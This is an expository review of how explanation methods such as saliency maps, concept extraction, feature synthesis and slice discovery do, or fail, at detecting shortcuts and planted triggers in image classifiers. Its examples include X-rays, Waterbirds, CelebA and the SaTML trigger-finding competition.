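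Suppose the model misclassifies 100 waterbirds, and the water concept is active in 20 of them before the step and 95 after. The first term is 0.75. If the water concept is active in 54 of 60 misclassified landbirds before the step and 27 after, the second term is 0.45. The score is 0.60, above the 0.55 at which Vitry and colleagues flag a concept. A feather concept that is already active in most of the misclassified waterbirds before the step would score much lower.

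They then tested whether the flagged concepts mattered by removing them from the activations of new images. The table shows accuracy on the combination of class and spurious attribute where the model did worst. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
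| Flagged concepts removed | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| Same number of random concepts removed | 43.7 ± 8.5 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

Without retraining, the gains are 17.9 and 10.4 percentage points. On CelebA, the results for random concepts vary so much that they don't clearly differ from those for flagged concepts. The repair is also far from complete. Retraining just the last layer with labels for the known spurious attribute brings worst-group accuracy to about 93% on Waterbirds and 88% on CelebA, though the Waterbirds figure comes from a larger network.

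On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts seem to capture the known shortcut, the background. An automatic labelling tool described their typical patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. On CelebA, the flagged concepts matched gender only weakly. Vitry and colleagues measured the match using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated yes-or-no variables and 1 for a perfect match. Among concepts with a statistically significant association, the average was 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others, and no concept exceeded 0.4. The researchers suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so a method that works with patches finds partial proxies such as long hair or eye make-up.

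This makes the CelebA list hard to use. One of the flagged concepts for "blond" consists of patches of long blond hair, with labels such as "human hair". A user checking a blond-hair classifier would probably consider this concept legitimate. Vitry and colleagues suspect it represents the hair's length or shape, but the patches show length and colour together. Removing the flagged concepts may improve the model without showing users what was wrong with it.

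They also tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. In models that relied on colour, the flagged concepts matched colour, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find them. The same concepts may have represented both colour and shape. In models trained on data where colour was uninformative, no concept scored above 0.7, which the researchers take as a sign that the method doesn't invent biases. But at their threshold of 0.55, it flagged an average of 1.4 to 2.1 concepts in these models. A user would have to check these false alarms, and removing the concepts made the models worse.

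False alarms could be more common with X-rays. The method assumes that a misclassified image contains clear evidence for its true class. This is reasonable for birds, but arthritis comes in degrees. A misclassified Grade 2 knee may be a mild case with little visible wear, while a Grade 3 knee mistaken for Grade 2 has worn cartilage. Correcting these errors could mean adding or removing the concept of a worn joint, which would then look spurious.

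### Comparing region rankings across three models

Achara and colleagues tested their three-network method, OSCAR, on chest X-rays, faces and brain scans. It measures the correlation between the image regions favoured by a suspect network and those favoured by a network that predicts an attribute such as sex, after adjusting for a reference network trained on balanced data. On brain scans, the correlation was 0.89.

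A permutation test checks whether a correlation this large could arise by chance. The program shuffles the regions of a ranking 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled rankings agree as strongly as the real ones. This gives the user a p-value instead of a map to interpret. However, shuffling treats the regions as interchangeable, and neighbouring regions usually have similar scores. By default, the maps come from Grad-CAM, which for a standard ResNet-50 starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells and enlarges it. Dividing the enlarged map into a finer grid therefore produces many regions with nearly identical scores, so the p-values are probably too small. The error matters little for a correlation of 0.9, but it could produce false alarms when the correlation is weak.

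A network can represent an attribute without relying on it for its predictions. A simple classifier could predict sex from the internal activations of the suspect X-ray network with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the balanced comparison network, which relied on sex much less, the AUC was still 0.91. A method that extracts concepts from activations could therefore list an attribute that the network hardly uses.

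However, the user has to name the attribute and have suitable data. Only 50 of the suspect X-ray network's training images went against the correlation between sex and diagnosis. Someone with no other images could build a balanced set of just 100, while the experiment's reference network had 10,000. For the brain scans, Achara and colleagues couldn't fully balance the data even with the whole collection available. The engineer couldn't balance hers at all, because every Grade 2 X-ray has a tag and no other X-ray does.

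Each attribute also requires its own pair of comparison networks, so checking 20 recorded attributes would mean training 40 networks and correcting for multiple testing. OSCAR can show where each recorded attribute matters, but it can't propose one that nobody recorded.

### Grouping the model's errors

Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of similar images, called slices, on which a model does badly, such as stop signs in snow. They cluster images by both their appearance and the model's errors, so no one has to name an attribute in advance. A person then describes what the images in each cluster have in common.

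Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are correct. They used a ResNet-18 that detects objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors. Fifteen computer science students with experience in machine learning or computer vision each saw 12 groups of 20 images. Each group came from one of two algorithms, Domino or PlaneSpot, or was a random sample of errors. For each group, the student wrote a hypothesis about where the model underperforms, such as "broccoli on pizza".

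The researchers then searched for other images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if

$$\text{accuracy on all images of the object} - \text{accuracy on matching images} > 0.2.$$

Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to check, and 51% of those were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The remaining 44 had fewer than 15 matching images, so the results provide little evidence about rare groups, where a user needs the most help.

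The students had no reliable way to tell which of their hypotheses were correct. For groups from the two algorithms, 61% of the hypotheses were correct overall, and 60% were correct when the description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the errors from a larger set of similar images. Suppose the model detects broccoli in 70% of all broccoli photographs and also in 70% of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza. It misses 60 of the 200, enough for an algorithm to form a group of 20 errors that all show pizza. The description "broccoli on pizza" would fit every image in the group, but the hypothesis that the model does worse on such photographs would be wrong.

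This is a reason not to judge concept extraction by how coherent the concepts look. In one test of ACE, participants picked out the image that didn't belong 99% of the time. That shows people find the clusters coherent, but they would find the pizza photographs coherent too.

People also described the same group differently. Three students saw each group, and for the two algorithms, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time. In 30% of cases, all three descriptions were different. So even when an algorithm finds a real problem, whether a user recognizes it depends partly on the user.

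A correct hypothesis might not identify a shortcut either. The model may miss broccoli on pizza because it relies on plates and bowls, or because the pieces are small and covered in cheese. The user would need a counterfactual test to find out which.

### How unknown was the signal?

Johnson and colleagues criticise the usual evaluations of slice discovery for checking only whether an algorithm recovers errors that somebody has already annotated. The same problem affects Waterbirds and CelebA. Everyone working on shortcuts knows which bias to expect in these datasets, so the people who design a program have this information even if the program does not receive it.

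Vitry and colleagues used the known bias to choose the patch size, the number of concepts and the threshold of 0.55. They chose the threshold from plots that compare each concept's score with its match to the bias, measured on Waterbirds by the share of background in the concept's patches. An engineer with an unfamiliar dataset couldn't make these plots. The CelebA experiment is a fairer test because it reuses the Waterbirds settings unchanged. The improvement there was smaller, and the flagged concepts were much harder to interpret.

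Scoring against one annotated bias can also penalise a method for finding a different, real shortcut. In CelebA, the method sometimes flagged dark backgrounds as evidence for "not blond". A model that relies on the background is flawed whether or not it also relies on gender. Dark backgrounds had a correlation of 0.32 with gender, but if the correlation had been zero, the evaluation would have counted the concept as a mistake.

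The aeroplane padding that SpRAy found and the hypotheses from Johnson and colleagues avoid these problems, because the researchers didn't know the answers in advance and checked the candidates afterwards. However, the padding is a single success, with no count of the shortcuts SpRAy missed. Johnson and colleagues report a success rate, but for weak spots in general rather than shortcuts specifically.

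Several of these methods also need data in which the shortcut causes visible harm. Slice discovery and Vitry and colleagues' score both rely on the model's errors. Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best with enough misclassified images, and suggest stress tests or images from a different source when there are too few. OSCAR needs a balanced reference network, which requires images in which the attribute and the label occur separately. The engineer has neither kind of image, because the tag and Grade 2 always occur together in her data.

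SpRAy, ACE and CRAFT don't need errors, so they suit her case better. With 25 concepts for each of the five grades, she would have at most 125 small sets of patches to look at, one of which might consist of lettering. She would then have to find it odd and test it by painting over the tags. Lettering can appear in these sets only because her own X-rays contain it.

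## What if no available image contains the signal?

Suppose the hospital that trained the knee network keeps its X-rays private, so the engineer has only the network and some X-rays from a clinic that doesn't use tags. The network still responds to lettering, so it will misgrade knees at a hospital that uses tags. But saliency maps and concept extraction work on images she already has, so she could compute a correct map for every X-ray and never see a tag.

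### Building an image from the network

Feature synthesis creates new images instead. A saliency map uses the gradient of a class score to show which pixels matter, and feature synthesis uses the same gradient to change them. The program starts from noise and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x \left[ S_c(x) - R(x) \right],$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The image gradually fills with whatever raises the score. The user supplies a network and a class and gets a picture, so if lettering raises the Grade 2 score, lettering may appear in it.

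Many methods optimise only a small patch $\delta$, which they paste onto ordinary images at random positions:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\text{position}} \left[ \log p(c \mid x \text{ with } \delta \text{ pasted in}) \right].$$

A patch that works on average over many images can't depend on the details of any one of them.

Keeping the generated picture recognisable is hard. With no penalty, the program tends to find images that strongly activate the network but look like noise to a person. If the penalty is strong, the picture may reflect the penalty more than the network. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods on the class "bee". The older method uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic photographs, and its pictures show bees. The paper's own method adjusts the prompt of a text-to-image model until the classifier responds, and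 its pictures show flowers without a bee. The flowers suggest that the classifier relies on the background, which the more sensible-looking pictures of bees would have hidden.

### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether such pictures help people find a planted signal. They altered a small share of the training data so that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet would associate 12 triggers with randomly chosen target classes:

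- Four triggers are patches, such as a smiley emoji or a green star. They worked on 92 to 98% of test images.
- Four are styles that change the whole picture, such as elephant skin or wood grain. They worked 82 to 100% of the time.
- Four are everyday objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. A photograph that happens to contain a fork may come out as "cicada". These worked only 31 to 43% of the time.

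They first tested attribution on an easier task than the engineer's, using 100 images that did contain a patch. They ran 16 attribution methods on these images and measured the correlation between each map and the true outline of the patch. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which takes no information from the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on both networks they tried. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

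The measure favours solid shapes. A patch covered about 8% of the image. If a map marked just a random tenth of the patch's pixels, its correlation with the full patch would be only about 0.30, even though every marked pixel would be correct. This may explain part of the advantage of occlusion, which scores whole patches. It doesn't account for the gradient methods' poor results, because an edge detector also draws thin lines and has the same disadvantage.

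### Picking the trigger from eight options

Casper and colleagues then evaluated nine synthesis methods, none of which received an image with a trigger:

- TABOR reconstructs a trigger pixel by pixel, with penalties that keep it small and smooth.
- Feature visualisation comes in four versions. It maximises either the output for the target class or the response of inner units linked to it, and it builds the picture either from waves (Fourier) or with a small pattern-drawing network (CPPN).
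- Adversarial patches optimise the pixels of a pasted patch directly.
- Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) get the patch from an image generator. One version adjusts the generator's internal activations to make a single patch, and the other retrains the generator to make many.
- SNAFUE synthesises patches too, then searches a collection of real photographs for ones that affect the network's activations in a similar way.

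For each trigger, crowdworkers saw ten pictures from one method and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 12.5%. The averages for each kind of trigger are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
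|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target class, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target class, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA, adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

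The combination scored highest, at 49%, but its lead over the best single method isn't statistically significant. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the trigger, then about 42% of answers came from recognising it, since $(0.49 - 0.125)/0.875 \approx 0.42$.

But people don't guess at random. On the style triggers, the group with all the pictures scored 8%, so the pictures must have led some of them to a wrong option. Pictures can also lead people to the right option by luck. TABOR has the highest score for styles, yet Casper and colleagues describe its pictures as essentially random noise and suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than like the others.

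The object triggers were the least reliable at fooling the network, yet the four best methods revealed them more easily than patches or styles. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the options for objects were words while those for patches and styles were images. Still, it suggests that a stronger signal isn't necessarily easier to find. A generator trained on photographs can draw a sandwich well, but it has no particular way to show that a whole picture looks like elephant skin. A blurred background is more like a style than an object, so synthesis seems to have trouble with the same kind of signal that saliency maps and TCAV missed.

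The methods also succeeded on different triggers. For the fork, 98% of people chose correctly with the adjusted generator and 1% with the retrained one. For the strawberry patch, the figures were 10% and 69%. Taking the best method for each of the eight patches and objects gives an average of 89%, compared with 70% for the group that saw everything. An engineer would be in that group's position, since she couldn't tell beforehand which method to trust.

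She would also lack two hints that the experiment gave the methods. One was the target class of every trigger. The other was the kind of picture a trigger worked on, if it worked on only one. For example, the green star caused only pictures of wallets to be classified as orangutans. Without these hints, someone would have to look at ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and nearly all of those classes would have no planted trigger. The survey had no question about a class without a trigger, so it can't show how often people would see a trigger that isn't there.

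### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more object triggers that Casper and colleagues kept secret for a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants in the main contest tried to beat 49% on the multiple-choice survey. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator, though style triggers remained hard to identify.

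In the second contest, entrants had to name the secret triggers themselves. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the rules: any means allowed, and one guess per trigger. These were the guesses, with the wrong ones in italics:

| Method | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
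| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | spoon | *basket* | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | spoon | *barrel* | *white dog* | *boxing gloves* |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, and at least three entries found each trigger. This is better evidence about unknown signals than the survey. In a multiple-choice question, a picture only has to look more like a spoon than like seven other things, and the options tell the user that "spoon" is a possibility, which the engineer would not know. Someone who has to name the object without options has almost no chance of being right by luck even once, and two entries got all four right.

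The test is still easier than hers because the entrants knew that a trigger existed, that it was an everyday object, and which class it led to. They were also specialists working with their own tools for up to six months, while the crowdworkers had a set of pictures. The results page lists only successful entries, so we don't know how many people tried and found nothing.

Boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, so one of SNAFUE's wrong guesses may be a real shortcut that nobody planted, though the scoring would count it as an error. Prototype Generation describes a related problem. When the objective was simply to maximise the class score, the network's ordinary features for the class tended to obscure the trigger, so the paper uses a different objective. Similarly, if a tag raises the Grade 2 score, a very worn joint might leave little room for it in the generated picture.

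### Searching with words

One of the two perfect entries doesn't synthesise pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, adapt TCAV so that the user can type a concept instead of collecting images of it:

1. Take CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one shared space.
2. Train a linear map $h$ that converts CLIP's representation of an image into the tested network's activations for that image.
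3. Apply the map to a word, which gives a concept vector $v = h(\text{CLIP}(\text{“spoon”}))$.
4. Compute how sensitive the class score is to $v$.

In the last layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights $w_c$, so the sensitivity is $w_c \cdot v$. This calculation requires no image of a spoon, and testing another thousand words takes almost no time.

With a long list of words, the engineer again has to tell spurious concepts from legitimate ones. For the main contest, Nicolson compared each word's score with its score in an ordinary ImageNet network and kept the words with the largest difference. Yun's team also compared the altered network with a normal one, which the engineer doesn't have.

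Nicolson and colleagues later ran an experiment without this comparison. They trained a network on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. This made the devices a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. They used 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as concepts. Of the 50 sentences with the highest scores for a collapsed lung, 44 mentioned devices and only two were relevant to the condition. For a network trained on the full data, 13 of the top 50 mentioned devices and 28 were relevant to the condition.

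Nicolson and colleagues knew what they had planted and counted the sentences that matched it. A reader who didn't know would probably still have noticed something, because the top five sentences were all about devices. The 13 sentences for the other network are harder to interpret, because they could be false alarms or a sign that it also uses devices to some extent.

This success depended on radiologists writing about tubes. They have little reason to mention the lettered tags in the corner of an X-ray, so a list of concepts taken from knee reports might well not include them.

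### From a picture to a name

Synthesis doesn't require a list, but someone has to work out what the picture shows. Moore and Shriver tried to automate this step in their entry, FEUD, by captioning the triggers it synthesised. The captions correctly mentioned a clownfish, a green star, a fork and a hamburger. But they described the apple as a blue and green object in someone's hands, the elephant skin as a plate of food with a banana, and the wood grain as a flock of birds on a branch. A user who read only the captions couldn't have told which were correct.

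SNAFUE uses real photographs because they are easier to describe, but they can be ambiguous. In one case the photographs shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues couldn't tell which of these affected the network. SNAFUE also can't show a feature that is missing from its collection. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four actual patches to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one among its top ten in only two cases.

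It may be possible to detect that a classifier has a problem without an image that contains the signal. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team received pairs of small image classifiers and had to identify which one in each pair labelled any image with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. The team changed every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, then compared the effects on the two networks. This identified the altered network in 82% of pairs, and in all of them after a hint directed the team to trucks. Integrated gradients identified it in 11 of 15 pairs, a result that random guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time. The pixel-change method could not reconstruct the triangle, however, and it needed a normal twin for comparison.

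These triggers are probably easier to find than accidental shortcuts. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that most people would recognise, and they note that networks tend to learn planted associations especially strongly. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* therefore calls the benchmark a basic sanity check.

The engineer has one advantage over the crowdworkers because she would have only 50 pictures to look at, ten for each of her network's five classes. But she would need a generator that can produce X-rays, and a generator trained only on untagged images might be unable to produce a tag. If something like lettering did appear in the pictures for Grade 2, she could run a counterfactual test on her untagged X-rays.

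## Have explanations uncovered shortcuts that nobody planted?

Researchers have found many shortcuts in image classifiers trained on ordinary data, and often credit an explanation method with the discovery. But in several of the best-known cases, they had good reason to distrust the network before they computed any explanation. The engineer with the knee X-rays has no such reason, so it matters what the researchers knew at the start, what the explanation added, and how they checked the result.

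### When poor results on outside data came first

The pneumonia detector that identified hospitals comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They wanted to know whether networks trained at one hospital work at others, and collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. A detector trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. (The AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without.)

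The labels suggested a reason. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore achieves

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.91 - 0.20) \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

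A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, did so for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, especially a metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. The heatmaps show that the hospital can be identified from the token. Because they explain the hospital network, they don't show that the pneumonia detector used the token, though people often cite them as evidence that it did.

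The network could also identify the hospital from clues other than the token. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells in its last feature map were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each cell draws on a large area of the image, so some may have picked up the token from a distance. Someone who painted over the token might see little change and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a shortcut.

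The best evidence about the pneumonia detector came from changing its training data. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This experiment shows, without using an explanation method, that the networks relied on which hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

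DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, started with an even stronger suspicion. Many published COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The researchers rebuilt such a detector, and it lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Simpler networks and stricter labels didn't close the gap. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that COVID-19 detectors went from accurate to poor when tested on sources they hadn't been trained on.

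Here the explanations did identify possible shortcuts outside the lungs. The saliency maps, which averaged integrated gradients over many baseline images, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted left–right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a generator to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. It changed the lungs, but also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

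To check the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. If $r$ of the $n$ random swaps have a larger effect, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{n + 1}.$$

For the negative X-ray, the new marker raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of the random patches had a larger effect (p = 0.005). Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a marker decides the prediction.

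The maps helped the researchers move from a general distrust of the data to specific features they could test. But the maps may not have been necessary. DeGrave and colleagues also averaged all the X-rays from each source, and the averages showed the differences in markers and borders. Anyone who suspected the sources could have found both features this way and then run the swap test.

Explanations could matter more for shortcuts that work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex equally well in X-rays from new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men at every hospital, a detector that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy on outside data, so the drop in accuracy that usually reveals a shortcut will be smaller or absent.

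### Searching ImageNet without a suspicion

Two searches of ImageNet are closer to the engineer's situation, because the researchers started without a known failure or a particular shortcut in mind. Both searches began with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. In such a network, the internal units tend to respond to things people can recognise, and synthetic images are easier to interpret.

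For each class, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ranked the 2,048 units in the network's last internal layer. They multiplied each unit's average activation for the class by its weight in the class score and kept the five units with the highest products. For each of these units, crowdworkers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of those images, and versions that exaggerated whatever the unit responds to. The crowdworkers then decided whether the feature the unit responds to was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

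Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for combinations of units instead. Let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of every unit's activation multiplied by its weight for class $k$, and $\bar\psi_k$ its average over the training images of that class. Principal component analysis finds the directions $v_l$ along which these lists vary most. The class score then splits into a constant and one contribution per direction:

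$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l s_l\, c_l(x).$$

Here $c_l(x)$ is how far the image's list lies from the average in direction $v_l$, and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$.

If some of the hummingbird photographs contain a bird feeder, they differ consistently from the rest, and the feeder may get its own component. Neuhaus and colleagues synthesised an image for each of the 128 strongest components and showed a person the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

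| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes searched | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features inspected | 1,160 | 10,000 |
| Who judged them | five crowdworkers per feature | one researcher, with a second checking the positives |
| Features judged spurious | 160 (14%) | 322 (3%) |
| Classes affected | 93 | 233 |

Neuhaus and colleagues needed about 45 seconds per class, or four and a half seconds per component. The whole search took 13 hours, so a person can search a very large dataset this way. The second person reviewed only the 337 components that the first had marked, so nobody rechecked the other 9,663 for missed shortcuts. The percentages in the table aren't comparable, because Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter criterion. They looked for features that can trigger the class without the object, so the synthetic image had to show mainly the spurious feature.

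Both teams then tested whether the features mattered. Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on the bird lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object. This comparison is lenient because it can set the most important spurious region against the least important part of the object.

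Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million other photographs for ones that showed the feature without the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. These are real photographs, so a clumsy mask or a pasted patch can't explain the result. But the researchers selected photographs on which the networks made the mistake. For hummingbirds, they checked 625 photographs that the first network had assigned to the class and found 77 that contained no hummingbird but that the other three networks also labelled as hummingbirds. This proves that the mistake happens but doesn't show how often a feeder causes it.

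The search through single units missed the feeder, although it is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the top five units for that class responded to very similar images. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among the higher-ranked ones, so examining more units per class would probably have revealed more spurious features.

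For the engineer, the weaknesses are reversed. Her tag is on every Grade 2 X-ray, so its effect is mostly in the average $\bar\psi_k$, which Neuhaus and colleagues subtract. Their method might give the tag no component at all, while a ranking by average activation could put it near the top. A feature that appears in 15% of the images contributes less to the average but more to the variation. She would do well to try both, and with five classes this would mean looking at only 75 features. (She would also have to train a robust network on her data, since her own is an ordinary ResNet-50.)

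### Signals without a location

Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals that a heatmap can't show. In a 2023 audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues found several such signals in five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions. All five had performed unsatisfactorily on a set of images that none had trained on, so here too the researchers knew that something might be wrong.

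The audit worked as follows:

1. Train a generator for each classifier that turns a photograph into two similar versions, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. The researchers designed the training so that the generator changes only features that affect the classifier's output.
2. Show the pairs to two dermatologists in random order, without telling them which version is which.
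3. Ask them to describe the differences in their own words.
4. Count how often each difference appears over thousands of images.

The dermatologists had no list of candidate signals, so they were searching for unknown ones. The most common difference between the paired images was a darker lesion, which doctors also treat as a warning sign. But the pairs also differed in the hair and texture of the surrounding skin, and in how pink the whole image was. DeGrave and colleagues doubt that saliency maps would have revealed most of these features, because the features overlap or extend over the whole image.

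To check the effect of the pink tint, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images. Making an image pinker moved one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the generated pairs had indicated. A systematic flaw in the generators would be unlikely to produce this match. The researchers couldn't run a similar test for most of the other features, because nobody knows how to add a feature such as skin texture without changing anything else. In some pairs the malignant version had darker surrounding skin, and they couldn't tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting.

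The audit shows that the classifiers respond to tint, but it doesn't show that tint predicted the diagnosis in their training data. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that differences in how people took or processed the photographs made tint predictive.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a program that detects manufacturing defects and found a different signal that has no specific location in the image. The program compares a photograph with images of flawless products, pixel by pixel, and reports a defect if even the closest ones differ too much. It worked surprisingly well for such a simple method, which made the researchers curious.

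A saliency map looked mostly reassuring because it highlighted the defects, though it also scattered some attribution over the background. To explain the background attribution, the researchers added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back before it enters the program. This doesn't change the prediction, but it lets the attribution method score frequencies as well as pixels. The background attribution came mostly from high frequencies, which represent very fine detail.

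They then resized the photographs with a better algorithm that smooths out this detail. The program then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although the image quality had improved. If a user thought to look at frequencies, a similar map might reveal that a network relies on a blurred background. Ordinary saliency maps failed to show this reliance in the tests with planted signals.

### When the researchers already had a candidate

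Some other discoveries are closer to confirmation. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied models that learn without task labels and represent similar images by similar numbers. Their method attributes the similarity of two images to pairs of matching features. It showed that CLIP gave two photographs of garbage trucks similar representations partly because both had a logo in the same corner. When they added the logo to every truck photograph, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. But earlier work had already reported this shortcut in ordinary classifiers.

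They also found that a medical version of CLIP matched COVID-19 X-rays by their text annotations. The data combined NIH X-rays with positive and negative ones from the online COVID-19 collection that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had used, so text was an obvious shortcut to look for. The new and more worrying possibility is that many classifiers may inherit the same shortcut from one general-purpose model.

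In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested their suspicion that skull-stripping, a routine preparation step that removes everything except the brain from a scan, gives networks an unintended cue. Networks trained on stripped scans were 81.6% accurate, compared with 71.1% for whole scans, and their saliency maps highlighted the outline of the brain. Networks trained on black-and-white versions of the stripped scans also reached up to 81.6%, so they didn't need the contrast between grey and white matter.

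Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the outline is a shortcut. Their evidence is weaker than in the other cases because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, which changes its shape. A network that relies on the outline may therefore be measuring real damage. The black-and-white scans also required new networks. The accuracy of those networks shows that shape is enough to perform this well, but not that the original network relied on shape alone.

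### Shortcuts found without an explanation method

Researchers have also found shortcuts by removing the part of the input that should matter. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, describes an earlier classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings. It also mentions COVID-19 detectors that did just as well when researchers covered the lungs in the images.

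The engineer could run a counterfactual test without knowing what the signal is, by covering the joint on her Grade 2 X-rays and checking whether the network still recognises the grade. If it did, she would know that it relied on something else, and could then cover the rest of the image piece by piece until the prediction changed. The test needs only a radiologist's knowledge of what should matter. It can't separate the joint from a signal that overlaps it, such as the look of a particular scanner. Covering the joint also produces an unusual image, so a wrong prediction wouldn't prove that the network had been using the joint.

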